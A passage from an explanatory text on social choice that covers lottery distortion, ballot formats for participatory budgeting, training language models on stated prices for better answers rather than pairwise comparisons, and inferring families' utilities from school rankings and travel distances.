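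Lotteries require more computation because both the distortion and the probabilities that minimise it are unknown. The problem multiplies each probability by the distortion, and a linear program can't handle products of unknowns. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian and colleagues replace each product with a single variable. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the new variables add up to the distortion, so the program minimises their sum. In the earlier example with three voters, the variables are 10/11 for a and 7/11 for b. Their sum is 17/11, a distortion of about 1.545, and dividing each variable by this sum gives the probabilities 10/17 and 7/17.

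They tried the program on 7,742 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with up to 14,081 voters and up to 1,080 alternatives. It took less than a second on half of the sets and less than a minute on 99 per cent. The earlier program by Boutilier and colleagues had a median time of 52 seconds and failed to finish within an hour on 20 sets. The comparison covers only running times, so the typical distortion of the best lottery on real ballots is still unknown, though anyone with the data could now compute it.

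For small numbers of alternatives, the same paper gives worst cases over all possible ballots:

| Alternatives | Best deterministic points rule found | Best lottery in proportion to points | Lower bound for every lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

With up to five alternatives, simple lotteries are thus close to the best possible. The worst-case loss is also much smaller than the growth rates suggest, at least for groups willing to use a lottery and accept unit-sum utilities.

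### Ballot formats tested on people

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. In this *participatory budgeting*, projects have different costs, and the organisers have to choose a ballot format. Benadè, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, compared four formats:

- Residents choose a set of projects that fits within the budget (a *knapsack vote*).
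- They rank projects by value.
- They rank projects by value for money.
- They cast threshold approval ballots.

Threshold ballots did better than the other ballot formats in the worst-case analysis, and experiments with data from real budgeting elections supported this. The ballots in those elections don't record utilities, so the experiments can compare formats only under assumptions about voters' utilities. They also can't show whether residents can apply a threshold to their own utilities.

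Asking people directly avoids the first problem. In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues had participants choose items to help them survive on a desert island. A limit on the total weight they could carry stood in for a city's budget. The researchers recorded how long each voting format took, whether people's answers were consistent between formats, and how much welfare the resulting choices achieved.

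The study calculated welfare by treating the points a participant gave an item as her utility for it, so it measures how well other ballot formats recover the outcome that points would have produced. If people give points carelessly, a ranking that departs from the points may be closer to what they want. The island was also imaginary, so participants had no real stakes and no reason to exaggerate. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) later used 1,800 participants to study voting formats, methods of adding up the votes, and how to evaluate the results.

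### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons between answers are the wrong kind of data for training language models, because they don't show how much better an answer is. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 to the developer, and model B has slightly better style on two others, which is worth 0.2 each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is worth far more overall.

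They prove that no method limited to such comparisons can always choose the model that the developer prefers. In the proof, model 1 is better on the first of two prompts and model 2 is better on the second. One possible developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but both give the same answers when comparing responses. Any such method must therefore choose the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them.

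The argument has the same structure as the bound for two agents with different favourites, except with prompts in place of agents. However, Whitfill and Slocum model the preferences of a single developer, who can compare gains on different prompts by deciding which whole model she prefers. The objection to interpersonal comparisons therefore does not apply to their theorem, but the theorem does not show how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

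They also reject inferring how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The model treats these improvements as equally important because people choose them equally often. Most data sets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one to the other.

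Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 prices. In one case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the price was 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal and informative, and the price was 0.13. The participants said naming a price took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple comparison.

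Nobody paid these prices, so they may differ from what people would have spent. The five participants also used different ranges of prices, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Like unit-sum utilities, this assumes that everyone has about the same amount at stake.

To test whether the prices were informative, they trained one model on prices and another on comparisons, then used both to predict prices that neither had seen. The squared error was 56 per cent lower for the model trained on prices. This shows that the prices weren't just noise, but the test favours the model trained on prices because it had to predict the same kind of answer it had learned from.

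A better test checked both training methods against a separate judgement, which was the participant's preference between two whole models. The models differed on only three prompts. Participants compared the answers and priced the differences, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 trials, while training on comparisons did so in 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, where the price-based choice was right 44 times and the comparison-based choice 16 times. Both counts include 12 trials in which the participant liked the models equally.

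This is the most direct evidence here that people can report useful intensities. But comparisons were usually enough, since both methods made the same choice in 88 per cent of trials. Prices might have a larger advantage with a different mix of prompts, for example if serious errors were rare but caused very large welfare losses.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a full language model, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely. Their version also sets a target for how much more likely it should become, in proportion to its price. In a simulation where another AI system supplied exact scores, the new method achieved a 50 per cent higher average score. It did better after 2,000 training steps than the standard method did after 14,000. Real people's prices are less precise than those scores, and the gains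 with real data were smaller:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, because the model trained on prices was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate where people cared more. But both models gave the preferred answer barely more often than chance, and both lost at least 94 per cent of their contests with GPT-4. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the differences as substance or style, so those two rows also depend on its classifications. Results for such a small model are limited evidence of how much prices would improve today's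 much stronger models.

### Inferring utilities from school choices

School authorities that assign places by ranking don't ask families to name a price, but families do reveal how far they are willing to travel. If a family lives 1 kilometre from school B and 4 kilometres from school A, and still ranks A first, then it values A's other advantages at 3 kilometres or more. Economists use this kind of trade-off to estimate the welfare effects of working assignment mechanisms. A simple model gives family i the utility

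u(i, j) = q(j) − d(i, j) + e(i, j)

for school j, where q(j) is the school's average appeal, d(i, j) is the distance in kilometres and e(i, j) is the family's own taste.

Suppose first that families rank schools honestly, as they can safely do under random serial dictatorship. Half of the families who live 3 kilometres farther from A than from B rank A higher, so A's average appeal is worth 3 kilometres more than B's. Among families who live 5 kilometres farther from A, 27 per cent rank it higher. If tastes have the bell-shaped distribution assumed in the Bradley–Terry model, this share implies a spread of 2 kilometres. A share of 5 per cent would imply a spread of only about 0.7 kilometres, meaning that families' tastes differ much less.

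With these estimates, a researcher can simulate utilities for every family, find the assignment with the highest total utility, and compare it with the actual one. The loss is measured in kilometres per family. Expressing it as a ratio would also require a zero point, such as the value of having no school place.

Rankings alone couldn't provide the unit either, since doubling every utility leaves them unchanged. The formula fixes the scale by assuming that each kilometre of travel lowers every family's utility by one unit. The worst case for matching, a loss of order √n with normalised utilities, depends on families who submit identical rankings but have very different utilities. Distance can separate some of them, since a family that ranks a remote school first must want it more than one that lives next door, but it can't separate families who differ in how much they mind travelling.

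Suppose two families compete for the last place at A, and the other will go to B. The first would travel up to 4 extra kilometres to attend A and the second only 1, so measured in distance, giving the place to the first gains 3 kilometres. Suppose also that the first family has a car, while the second has to walk with two small children. If each kilometre takes the second family ten times as much effort, its gain from A is equivalent to 10 of the first family's kilometres, and it should get the place. Its ranking and its willingness to travel would be the same if a kilometre took both families equal effort, so an estimate that uses distance as its common unit can't show whether some families have far more at stake. It assumes a rate of exchange between families, much as the metric model of elections does.

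Researchers could let the burden of travelling a kilometre vary with observed characteristics such as car ownership or income. That would explain why some families travel less, but it would not show how to weigh a kilometre of travel for one family against a kilometre for another.

Many rankings aren't honest, because some mechanisms reward families for misreporting their preferences. Under *immediate acceptance*, also called the Boston mechanism, each school first admits families who ranked it first and considers others only if places remain. A family that fails to get a popular first choice may find its second choice already full, so it may do better to rank a safer school first.

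Such rankings can contain more information about intensity than honest ones. Suppose a family has a 30 per cent chance of a place at A if it ranks A first, and is otherwise sent to an unpopular school, C. If it ranks B first, it is certain to get B. If a and b measure how much better A and B are for this family than C, ranking A first gives an expected gain of 0.3a and ranking B first gives b. A family that ranks A first therefore shows that a is at least 3.3 times b, while an honest ranking of A above B would show only that a is at least as large as b. The choice between a gamble and a certain outcome reveals relative intensities within one family, but comparing intensities between families still requires a common unit.

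This inference depends on what the family believes about its chances. If it thinks the chance at A is 10 per cent, it will rank B first even when A is nine times as good. A researcher who assumes the family knows the true figure of 30 per cent would conclude that A is at most 3.3 times as good, and so underestimate the family's loss from going to B.
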